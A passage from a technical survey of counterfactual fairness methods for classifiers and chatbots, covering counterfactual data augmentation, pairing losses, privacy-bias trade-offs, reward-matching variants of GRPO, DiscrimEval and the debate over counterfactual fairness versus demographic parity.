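Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon clothing reviews, where the reviewer's opinion causes the text. They made the words "the" and "a" carry an irrelevant signal that correlated with the review score, then reversed the signal and counted how many predictions flipped. The conditional penalty reduced flips to 1.4 percent, while the marginal penalty reduced them to 2.8 percent at best and badly damaged accuracy. In another experiment, the model predicted whether a product was tagged as clothing, and the team swapped positive and negative adjectives. The product determines what people write, so the marginal penalty was again the wrong choice. It made the model more sensitive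 to the swaps than using no penalty did.

Both penalties compare whole groups, so unequal treatment of individuals can cancel out. A pairing loss compares two versions of the same item, so it is preferable when the copies are good.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it general patterns from a very large collection of text, and fine-tuning adapts it to a particular task. Developers can use counterfactual data in either stage.

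Webster and colleagues pretrained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia sentences and their gender-swapped copies. They then fine-tuned it to rate how similar two sentences are. In one test, the model compared sentences such as "A nurse is walking" with "A man is walking" and with "A woman is walking". The difference between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each occupation at 0.56 for ordinary BERT and 0.06 for the model trained on pairs, though the second figure varied a lot between runs. Both models scored 0.89 on the ordinary rating task.

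Both models learned some gendered associations during fine-tuning, but the one pretrained on pairs learned fewer. This is the main advantage of pretraining on pairs, since one treated model can serve many tasks. But when the team fine-tuned the models to predict occupations from biographies, pretraining on pairs did not weaken the link between an occupation's gender balance and the gap in true positive rates.

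The word list covered words like "man" and "woman" but not names, and associations with names hardly changed. The team therefore trained BERT further, swapping only names beginning with A to M. They counted how many of the model's completions per sentence template were significantly linked to gender. Replacing each name with one of the opposite gender reduced the count for those names from 3.9 to 2.6, but choosing the new name's gender at random reduced it to 1.2. Random choice also reduced the count for the unswapped names, those beginning with N to Z, from 2.5 to 2.0.

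Qian and colleagues used their rewriting model, the perturber, to alter the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data, both or neither. Then they changed the gender, race or age of people mentioned in the test items and counted how many predictions changed. The table shows results for models pretrained on 16 and 160 gigabytes of text.

| Stage with altered data | Predictions changed, 16 GB (%) | Predictions changed, 160 GB (%) | Average task score, 160 GB |
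|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.75 | 4.66 | 84.29 |
| Pretraining | 4.25 | 3.57 | 84.65 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.08 | 3.23 | 83.91 |
| Both | 3.39 | 3.19 | 84.09 |

Fine-tuning on altered text reduced the changes slightly more than pretraining on it did, and took far less compute. For the larger dataset, altering the pretraining text as well reduced the changes by only another 0.04 points. Fine-tuning on altered text lowered the average task score by about half a point with the larger dataset and almost a full point with the smaller one.

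On one small task, however, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning on altered data raised the share of changed predictions from 4.03 to 6.45 percent. The same perturber produced both the training copies and the test copies, which probably makes the results look better than they would with copies from another source. The models are also far smaller than those of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for newer models.

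Most developers start from a model someone else pretrained, so fine-tuning is their only practical choice. They should check the model's general language ability afterwards, because Parihar and colleagues found that further training on plain word swaps can damage it.

### What narrow edits teach a model

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied edits that flip the label, whereas the attribute swaps in CDA normally keep it. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The two children are eating something" follows from a picture caption about two children eating pizza, but changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the statement false.

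If every edit changes only the verb, all the other words appear equally often with both labels. The model learns to rely on verbs and ignore the rest, so it can miss an error caused by changing "two" to "three". Joshi and He proved that, in a simplified linear model, training on such pairs is worse than training without edited data if the edited features carry less than about 77 percent of the useful signal.

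They found the same problem in a real language model. They trained one version on 700 original examples and 700 copies in which people had inserted words, and another on 1,400 ordinary examples. The edited data raised accuracy from 74.9 to 79.3 percent on new examples with inserted words, but cut it from 69.3 to 55.0 percent on examples whose answer depended on a negation. Mixing several types of edit, without changing the total number of examples, made the model more accurate on text from other sources.

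Training on pairs that swap an attribute but keep the label teaches the model to ignore the edited words. The model can still use proxies for the attribute that nobody edited, such as hobbies.

Joshi and He's warning applies directly when a developer adds asymmetric pairs with separate labels. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ only in the identity term, so a training set full of such pairs would teach the model to judge toxicity by identity terms alone. These pairs should be a small part of the data, alongside toxic and harmless comments about the same groups that differ in other words.

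### Training with privacy protection

Organisations that train on sensitive text may want to stop a model from revealing it. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $T$ of possible models, a private training method $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta$$

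Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. To provide this privacy, the training program limits the size of the update each example can cause (clipping) and then adds random noise.

Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, found that differential privacy can increase bias. They fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small language model, and had it complete sentences about men and women. Without differential privacy, the completions about women were on average 0.016 more toxic than those about men. The gap was 0.052 with $\varepsilon = 3$ and 0.087 with the weaker protection of $\varepsilon = 20$. Across all their measures, bias tended to fall as privacy weakened, but not smoothly.

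Clipping seems to be part of the cause. Text with many female words produced larger updates than text with many male words, so clipping removed more of what the model could have learned from it.

Adding gender-swapped copies reduced the extra bias that came with differential privacy. In one comparison, the toxicity difference was 0.027 without privacy, 0.098 with $\varepsilon = 50$, and 0.065 with the same privacy and the copies, so the copies removed about half of the increase. Altering more of the data generally reduced the increase further. The correlation between the share altered and the increase in bias was −0.97 for one measure but only −0.28 for another, and each correlation is based on just five shares.

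Using both members of a pair can weaken the privacy guarantee, because each person's text appears in two records. When $\delta = 0$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for each record becomes $2\varepsilon$ for each person. To avoid this, the developer can clip the two members together as a single record, or use substitution, which keeps only one version.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Where to start | What to check |
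|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a very large text collection | Substitution | Words and names missing from the swap list |
| Fine-tuning a classifier with reliable pairs | A pairing loss with a small weight | Missed positives in each group |
| Correcting a finished model with little computing time | A short phase of one-sided training | Bias in the opposite direction |
| Some pairs deserve different outputs | Separate labels for those pairs and a pairing loss on the others | Whether the model still tells them apart |
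| Known groups but no reliable copies | The marginal or conditional penalty that fits the causes | Unequal treatment of individuals |
| Private training | Substitution, or pairs clipped as one record | Bias with and without the privacy protection |

In most other cases, two-sided CDA is a sensible method to try first because it works with any training program. If a gap remains, the developer can add a pairing loss without making new copies.

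To choose the weight, a developer can train models with weights such as 0, 0.05, 0.5, 1 and 5, and measure the counterfactual gap and each group's error rates on held-out data. The smallest weight that brings the gap below an agreed limit is usually the best choice, since models trained with larger weights miss more toxic comments or qualified applicants. Each weight needs several training runs, because results can vary more between runs of the same method than between methods.

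*FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a free Python package that can make these comparisons easier. The package provides bias tests and a range of debiasing methods through one interface and works with the widely used Hugging Face library.

This kind of pairing loss needs a single score to compare. A chatbot's two answers can use different words and still be equally good, so developers can use reinforcement learning on paired prompts instead.

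## Training chatbots with paired prompts

In an example from Demir and colleagues, a man and a woman each ask a chatbot to explain fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. The man gets a plain comparison. The woman gets a similar one plus "considerations for women", where the chatbot describes a fixed rate as safer because women are more likely to face financial hardship. This advice relies on an assumption about her finances, which she never mentioned.

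Comparing the wording of the two answers would not isolate such an assumption, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and the same prompt sent twice usually produces two different texts. A harmful difference may also take up only a few words, such as extra reassurance or an explanation that is too simple. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of career advice in which hedging, politeness and negative framing varied with the user's demographic group.

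### Comparing answers to users with different names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) studied how OpenAI's models treat the person they are talking to. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers could resend a real user's message under another name. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. Their 1.1 million English prompts covered 66 tasks, and the names suggested two genders and four races.

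A second model, GPT-4o, read pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance, so the team subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes:

$$H = P(\text{stereotyped pair}) - P(\text{reversed pair})$$

Suppose users ask for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Women get education projects 60 percent of the time, and men get them 50 percent of the time. The chance that a woman gets education and a man gets engineering is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. The chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. $H$ is the difference, 10 percentage points. If women and men both got education projects half the time, $H$ would be zero, although a quarter of the pairs would still match the stereotype by chance.

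When the team told GPT-4o, the judge, which answer had gone to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They therefore withheld this information and had the judge work out which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

For gender, $H$ was below 0.1 percent on a random sample of chats for all six models. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent. The other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. The team found no significant differences in answer quality but did find small differences in style. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's language as simpler for women in 52.1 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent means no difference.

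The gender stereotype results are the most reliable, because GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human raters, compared with 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users and 0.48 for simple language. The rates were also about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions, so an auditor should test each way that a product stores names.

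Changing a name also leaves the rest of the message unchanged. People from different groups may write differently or ask about different things, and this test cannot detect unequal treatment based on those differences.

In *ConsistencyAI* (November 2025), Banyas and Vispute asked 25 newer models for five facts on each of 15 topics, on behalf of 100 invented users. They converted the answers to embeddings and measured how similar they were across users. The models scored from 0.67 to 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. A model that varies its facts at random could also score low, so as a control, they had each model answer the same user 100 times. Even with this control, similarity doesn't show whether a difference harms anyone.

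### Comparing yes-or-no decisions

DiscrimEval is a simpler test in which the model gives a one-word answer. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They used a language model to help write 70 scenarios, each about a decision that could benefit the person described, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. They then filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts.

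They recorded the probability $p$ that the model would answer "yes" and compared each group with a baseline, a white man of 60:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{baseline}}}{1-p_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A score of 0 means equal treatment. If the baseline has a 50 percent chance of a "yes", a score of 1 means the group has a 73 percent chance. The team averaged the scores over the scenarios, using a regression to estimate the uncertainty.

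Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over the baseline, and it disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when names conveyed them. Some instructions removed most of the differences. Telling the model that the law forbids discrimination, or telling it to decide as if it had not seen the demographic details, cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50 percent chance of a favourable decision to about 54 percent. The new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones. The correlation matters because a model that rejected everyone would also have a discrimination score of zero.

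DiscrimEval's paired prompts may differ in more than the demographic terms. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* analyses a set of 9,450 prompts with the same structure, very probably DiscrimEval. Apart from the race term and the choice of "a" or "an", only 161 of the 1,890 groups of prompts were identical across the five races. The rest had other differences in wording, which could add to a measured difference or hide one.

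Instructions also worked less well in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026). The study had models rate teachers from classroom transcripts, with an irrelevant fact about the teacher added. On a seven-point scale for classroom management, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated the same lesson 0.47 points lower when the teacher was described as a white woman than when the teacher was described as a Black man. The difference was 0.17 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.16 for GPT-5. Asking the same question twice without the extra fact changed these models' average ratings by at most 0.03.

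Nam and Demszky found that GPT-5's ratings were 0.37 higher when the teacher's experience was described favourably than when it was described unfavourably. Telling GPT-5 to consider only relevant information did not reduce the difference, which was then 0.45. If developers can't rely on instructions, they have to change the model itself.

### Why ordinary training increased the differences

Developers often use reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, and a second model, the reward model, scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model has learned from human judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

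Reward models can have biases of their own. Demir and colleagues cite *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), which found that adding "I am a woman." in front of otherwise identical answers changes these models' preferences.

To study how training on paired prompts affects a chatbot, Demir and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, built 2,582 prompt pairs. The prompts differ in race (Black or white) in 1,636 pairs and in gender (female or male) in the other 946. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. The resulting model treated the two versions of a prompt similarly but was not very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on pairs labelled "same", meaning that both versions should get equivalent answers.

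Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each prompt and standardizes their rewards:

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. If the reward model gave every answer to a white user an extra point, $\bar r$ would also rise by a point, so $r_i - \bar r$ and $s$ would stay the same.

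This protects against one kind of bias but not another. The team showed this by scoring answers under both versions of a prompt. They used only answers without words for race or gender, so the text was the same for both users. The table gives the average reward under the white or male prompt minus the reward under the Black or female prompt.

| Pairs | All answers | Answers written for the white or male user | Answers written for the Black or female user |
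|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

If the reward model simply favoured white users, the last two figures for race would be equal. We can split them into two parts:

$$0.331 = 0.242 + 0.089 \qquad\qquad 0.153 = 0.242 - 0.089$$

The reward model has a constant preference of 0.242 for the white prompt, and standardizing removes it. An answer also gets a bonus of 0.089 when the reward model scores it under the prompt it was written for. For gender, this bonus is about 0.15. Standardizing doesn't remove the bonus, because answers that match what the reward model associates with the group score higher than other answers to the same prompt. Over many training steps, the chatbot learns to write differently for each group.

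Eloundou and colleagues had found the opposite at OpenAI. On a selection of tasks, their finished models showed 3 to 12 times less harmful gender stereotyping than the same models before reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible. OpenAI's models started with a lot of bias, while Demir and colleagues had deliberately chosen a model with little. OpenAI may also have applied other remedies at the same stage, and its test counted only harmful stereotypes. Reinforcement learning moves a chatbot towards responses that its reward model scores highly, so it can reduce or add bias.

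### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Ordinary GRPO does not compare the answers to one version of a prompt with the answers to the other. Demir and colleagues tried four ways to compare them.

Response Matching compares the model's probabilities for the next word under both prompts at each point in an answer, and penalizes any difference. This is close to an ordinary pairing loss, and it also penalizes harmless differences, such as "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

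Reward Symmetrization scores each answer twice and averages the rewards. A simple program $\tau$ swaps the words for race or gender in an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the reward model scores the result under the other prompt $x'$:

$$r^{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\,]$$

Averaging an answer's rewards under the two prompts lowers its score if it does well only under its own prompt. But the average doesn't reflect how far apart the two rewards are. An answer with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it scores higher than one that gets 5 under both prompts.

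Reward Expectation Matching compares the average reward of all the answers to one prompt with the average for the other, and adjusts the training rewards to bring the averages together. For an answer to the first prompt, the adjusted reward is

$$z_i - \alpha\,(\bar r_{-i} - \bar r')(r_i - \bar r_{-i})$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, $\bar r'$ is the average for the second prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Leaving answer $i$ out of its own comparison keeps the estimate unbiased.

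Suppose that three answers to the woman's prompt get rewards of 6, 4 and 2, that three answers to the man's prompt get 3, 2 and 1, and that $\alpha$ is 0.1, the value used in the experiments. For the woman's best answer, the other two average 3 and the man's answers average 2. The correction is

$$-0.1 \times (3-2) \times (6-3) = -0.3$$

The same calculation gives 0 for her middle answer and +0.9 for her worst one. These adjustments change the standardized rewards for her three answers from 1.22, 0 and −1.22 to 0.92, 0 and −0.32. Training now pushes less hard towards answers that raise the woman's average. For the man, the formula has the opposite sign. The reward for his best answer rises by 0.375 and the reward for his worst falls by 0.225, so training pushes his average up faster.

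The weakness is that rewards for different prompts may not be on the same scale. A reward model is trained only to judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so it could add 2 points to every answer to the woman and still rank those answers correctly. The gap in the example would then not be evidence of any difference between the answers.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves this by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt. It rewrites the man's answers for a woman, scores them under her prompt, and compares the averages. It then does the reverse under the man's prompt. The quantity to reduce is

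$$\tfrac12\big(E[r(x,y)] - E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(E[r(x',y')] - E[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are answers to the first and second prompts. If the woman's prompt adds 2 points to everything, the man's rewritten answers get 5, 4 and 3. They average 4, the same as the woman's answers, and the apparent gap disappears.

The swapping program runs on every answer during training, so Demir and colleagues limited it to fixed rules. It leaves phrases like "Black Friday" alone, but it doesn't change names and, like a simple word list, it changes the gender of everyone in the text. A language model could make better swaps but would be slower and might add its own biases.

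### What the training achieved

Demir and colleagues tested each model on pairs held out from its training. Three language models judged the open answers, scoring each from 0 to 4 on four criteria: whether the advice would be the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether it avoided unprompted comments about the group. The team averaged each judge's scores, took the median of the three averages, and converted it to a scale of 0 to 100.

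Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but lowered its score on all four criteria. The resulting model also had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, where the team used 280 prompts covering Black and white men and women aged 30. It had the lowest accuracy on the 698 questions from Wang and colleagues' Difference Awareness test that call for equal treatment. The four alternatives produced models about as helpful as the one trained with ordinary GRPO, and the judges scored Transformed Reward Expectation Matching highest.

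Each method left a different kind of problem in the open answers.

| Method | Typical remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Response Matching | Short phrases about the user's group, after which the answers drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Whole paragraphs about the user's group |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Talk of identity or diversity for one group only, and some changes in the advice |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Unneeded disclaimers, such as "male or female" |

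Response Matching did well on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, but much worse on open answers. After training, a model told a white user that race has no bearing on saving money. It referred a Black user to Black-led banks, charities and churches, and added that Black people who save regularly reach their goals "70% faster". The pair of answers scored 57.8. Matching the next word keeps a one-word answer stable, but a small difference early in a long answer can change the text that follows.

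Reward Symmetrization probably produced so much commentary because the reward model gives it high scores under both prompts, and averaging doesn't discourage it. The added advice to the woman in the mortgage example came from a model trained this way.

In another example, the model with ordinary training was asked how to help a Black grandmother choose a Medicare plan and wrote that she "requires culturally competent, patient-centered support", which it didn't write about a white grandmother. Its two answers scored 46.9 as a pair, while those from the model trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, the best method, scored 95.3. These are selected examples, so the size of the difference is not typical of all the pairs.

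All four methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it. With Reward Expectation Matching, the model ended with a far larger gap on DiscrimEval than it had at the start. Even with the best method, the reward model scored answers written for a group 0.41 to 0.97 points higher, depending on the group, than answers written for the other group with the words swapped. This difference was close to zero before training.

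A standard multiple-choice test would have missed most of this. On BBQ, a set of questions designed to trigger stereotypes, every trained model, including the one with ordinary training, appeared less biased than the starting model. Developers who test a chatbot only with multiple-choice questions may conclude that it has improved while its open answers are getting worse.

However, the judges' scores are noisy. For pairs labelled "same", all three judges gave the same score 81 percent of the time, but a measure that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. That measure was low partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. Each judge also saw only one answer at a time and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other user. Averaging over many pairs reduces random error, but not any bias that the judges share.

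Real training data also include prompts whose answers should depend on the attribute. In another experiment, the team added pairs labelled "different" and prompts about no one in particular, but applied their methods only to the "same" pairs. The judges still preferred the results to those of ordinary training, and answers to the "different" pairs stayed about as good as at the start. But the gap on DiscrimEval grew as large as it did with ordinary training. The model trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching also did worse than the others on questions that call for different treatment, so it may have learned to ignore the attribute too often.

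All these results come from one small model, one reward model and two attributes. A better reward model might be the most direct remedy. Demir and colleagues cite attempts to retrain reward models so that demographic words affect them less, and plan to work on this themselves.

### Training towards the answer to a clean prompt

A developer can also remove the demographic details from a prompt and use the answer to this version as the target. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) did this with about 1,500 medical questions. A stronger model, Gemini, answered each question without demographic details. The model being trained then gave two answers to a version that mentioned a randomly chosen race or gender. An embedding model measured which of the two was closer in meaning to Gemini's answer, and training made the model more likely to give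 that answer than the other.

Before this training, one medical model's probability of recommending a scan differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points on 6 of 10 questions, and by 35 points on one. Training reduced the differences in all four models on every type of task, with no major loss of accuracy on 500 biomedical questions. It worked almost as well when each model was its own teacher. The closer answer is not always the fairer one, since both may be fair or both unfair, so the method relies on many comparisons favoring the fairer answer on average.

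Poulain and colleagues used a form of preference training, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_{c} - \Delta_{r})\big)$$

where $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are the changes, since training began, in the log probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two changes matters. With $\beta = 0.1$, suppose that $\Delta_c$ falls from 0 to −2 and $\Delta_r$ from 0 to −6. The loss improves from 0.69 to 0.51, although the preferred answer is now only about a seventh as likely as before.

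When Nam and Demszky trained models to prefer the expert's rating of a lesson to their own biased rating, three of the four ended up giving every lesson the same score, which removed the bias but made them useless. They therefore had each model write out its reasoning with and without the irrelevant fact about the teacher, and trained it to prefer the reasoning written without that fact. They also added an ordinary loss that rewards predicting the experts' scores.

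This combination reduced bias by 84 percent on average and raised the rank correlation with the experts' scores by 52 percent, though the correlation was still low, at 0.16 to 0.23. Training on the experts' scores alone did not help, and it raised the bias of Llama 8B from 0.23 to 1.20 points.

They trained the models only on statements about a teacher's experience, then tested them on other kinds of irrelevant information. The table shows how far each kind shifted ratings of instructional support, in points on a seven-point scale, before and after training. In the column for race and gender, a negative number means a lower rating for a white woman than for a Black man.

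| Model | Experience (used in training) | Formal education | Race and gender | The user's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.30 → 0.05 | 1.17 → 0.39 | −0.47 → −0.07 | 1.22 → 0.92 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.47 → 0.04 | 0.94 → 0.16 | −0.11 → −0.24 | 3.22 → 3.83 |
| Llama 3B | 0.79 → 0.15 | 0.94 → 0.12 | −0.46 → −0.01 | 0.22 → 0.38 |
| Llama 8B | 0.23 → 0.04 | 0.62 → 0.00 | −0.11 → 0.04 | 1.32 → 0.50 |

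The benefit carried over well to education, which is also about competence. For race and gender, the shift shrank in three models but more than doubled in Qwen 7B. A developer who wants equal treatment by race should therefore include race in the training pairs.

Preference training can also make a model depend on irrelevant features. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* analyzes this mathematically for a simplified kind of model and traces the problem partly to the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answers in a dataset happen to be warmer whenever the user is a woman, the model can learn to give women warmer answers.

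*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) argues that both DPO and an older form of reinforcement learning have major drawbacks for reducing bias, and uses GRPO with a reward model trained to recognize biased text. This method scores each answer separately, so it can discourage an openly sexist answer, but it does not correct for a woman getting a simpler explanation than a man if neither text is offensive.

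Demir and colleagues also describe consistency training, in which a model learns to respond to a prompt containing a biasing detail as it would without that detail. Developers can fine-tune the model on the answer or reasoning it gave to the prompt without the detail, or train its internal activity to be closer to what it was for that prompt. Neither method needs a rejected answer.

All methods that use a clean prompt depend on the model, or its teacher, answering that prompt well. If a medical model gives advice suited to white men whenever the prompt doesn't describe the patient, training will extend that advice to everyone else. Copying the clean answer closely can also penalize a harmless change of name or pronoun. The method also assumes that the detail should make no difference, so Poulain and colleagues advise checking the questions for exceptions such as complications of pregnancy.

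Matching rewards across a pair doesn't require a clean prompt, but it depends on the reward model scoring answers accurately and the swapping program making correct swaps. It also allows the two answers to differ if they score equally well. If the reward model gives the same score to cautious investment advice for a woman and bold advice for a man, the averages match and training doesn't remove the difference.

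## Whether equal treatment of pairs gives equal results across groups

Suppose an app uses a classifier to choose which profile photographs to promote, and the classifier picks everyone with long hair and nobody else. Among the app's users, 90 percent of women and 10 percent of men have long hair. An auditor edits each photograph to change the person's sex but not their hair. The prediction never changes, so the counterfactual gap is zero, but the app still promotes 90 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men.

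Whether this classifier meets counterfactual fairness depends on why hair length is correlated with sex. If sex affects hair length, for example because custom encourages women to grow their hair, a correct counterfactual example would often change the hair as well, and the classifier would fail. If something other than sex causes the correlation, the auditor was right to leave hair length unchanged, and the classifier passes. Researchers disagree about when a model can pass and still give groups unequal results.

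### The dispute over demographic parity

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that a counterfactually fair model must give equal results across groups. The model's predictions don't change with the attribute, so they can vary only with a person's background factors. If those factors have the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, which is demographic parity. The proof therefore assumes that the background factors are independent of the attribute. This assumption fails for the hair-length classifier, because whatever makes people grow their hair is more common among women.

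The assumption can also fail in practice. Rosenblatt and Witter rebuilt the two counterfactually fair predictors from the law school study, one based on estimated knowledge and the other on remainders. The knowledge predictor's outputs showed no sign of a difference across four combinations of race and sex, but the remainder predictor's outputs clearly differed. The remainders were unevenly distributed, probably because subtracting an average effect for race and another for sex can leave other differences between the groups.

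Their second claim is the converse, that a trivial change can make a predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. One can call the prediction itself the background factor and write a causal model in which the attribute doesn't affect it, so that changing the attribute doesn't change the prediction.

Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that calling a number a background factor doesn't make it a real cause of anything. Silva gives a counterexample, restated here with the incomes from the section on tables. Incomes center on 30 in one group and 40 in the other, with the same spread. A lender scores applicants by how far their income is above or below their group's average, so the scores have the same distribution in both groups and any cutoff gives demographic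 parity.

Someone in the lower-paid group who earns 42 scores 12. If the same factors raise income equally in both groups, this person would have earned 52 in the other group and still scored 12, so the lender is fair. If the factors that raise income in one group lower it in the other, the person would have earned 28 and scored −12. The data fit both accounts and demographic parity holds under both, so we can't use either to tell which is true.

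The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter let the modeller choose a causal model to suit the predictor, and they acknowledge earlier work showing that their result fails when the causal model is fixed in advance. Silva treats the causal model as a claim about the world. An auditor needs Silva's approach, because under Rosenblatt and Witter's, any lender with equal approval rates across groups could pass by inventing a suitable causal model.

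Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest causal graph, but not in general. Suppose the country where someone's parents were born affects that person's religion. A bank that uses the parents' birthplace to decide whom to approve will pass a test that changes only religion, since changing a person's religion wouldn't change where their parents were born. Its approval rates can still differ widely between religions. Kusner and colleagues suggest that a developer who thinks this is wrong should reconsider which attributes to protect, and Silva adds that the definition leaves this choice to people.

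Equal treatment of pairs also doesn't guarantee equal results across groups when a developer allows some effects of the attribute. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if there are no hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness in the Berkeley example implies demographic parity, meaning equal admission rates for men and women. Berkeley admitted a larger share of men than of women, so under that assumption its admissions were not counterfactually fair. They could still have been fair under the path-specific version, which allows gender to affect admission through the applicant's choice of department.

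### Which group statistic corresponds to fair pairs

The right statistic to compare with depends on how the attribute and label became linked in the data, and it is not always demographic parity. Anthis and Veitch (2023) show this in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, where they consider three cases.

- **Measurement error.** Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution, but race doesn't affect who commits them. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
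- **Selection on the label.** Both illness and wealth make people more likely to have a lab test, and the data include only people who had one. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds.
- **Selection on the predictors.** People's finances and their protected attribute affect whether they use a certain bank, and the data include only its customers. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of actual outcomes in every group.

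In an example of the second case, there are 100 rich and 100 poor patients, and 20 in each group are sick. Every sick patient gets a test, as do 40 of the healthy rich patients and 20 of the healthy poor ones. The data include only tested patients. A model that uses the lab result flags 90 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy, whatever their wealth, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it flags 22 of the 60 rich patients in the data, or 37 percent, and 20 of the 40 poor ones, or 50 percent. Forcing those two rates to match would make the model respond to wealth.

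Anthis and Veitch checked all three cases on the Adult income data, using an invented attribute and adding each kind of bias. For each case, they built a counterfactually fair predictor and measured three differences between the groups, where 0 means equality.

| Bias added to the data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
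| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the matching statistic is close to zero, so an auditor who uses the wrong statistic may reject a fair model.

These equivalences depend on three strong assumptions: nothing else in the causal model affects the attribute, no two effects cancel exactly, and the attribute has no real effect on the outcome. The first does not hold in the hair-length case, where something else links the attribute to another feature. The third does not hold in many disputes about jobs and loans, where discrimination has affected people's actual performance or ability to repay.

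### Testing both kinds of fairness on the same faces

In work first presented in 2024, Jung and colleagues argue that photographs often violate the first assumption. A table records a person's sex as a fixed fact that comes before everything else in the row. In a photograph, the attribute is a set of visible features such as a beard or a jawline, and these can correlate with hair length or accessories without causing them.

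The researchers built two test sets, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, by editing photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and LFW, another public collection of faces. They chose originals balanced by sex and by the label the classifier had to predict (blond hair for CelebA, smiling for LFW). They gave an image editor the instruction "turn the woman into a man" or the reverse, and kept an edit only if at least three of five annotators approved it. This left 230 pairs in CelebA-CF and 144 in LFW-CF.

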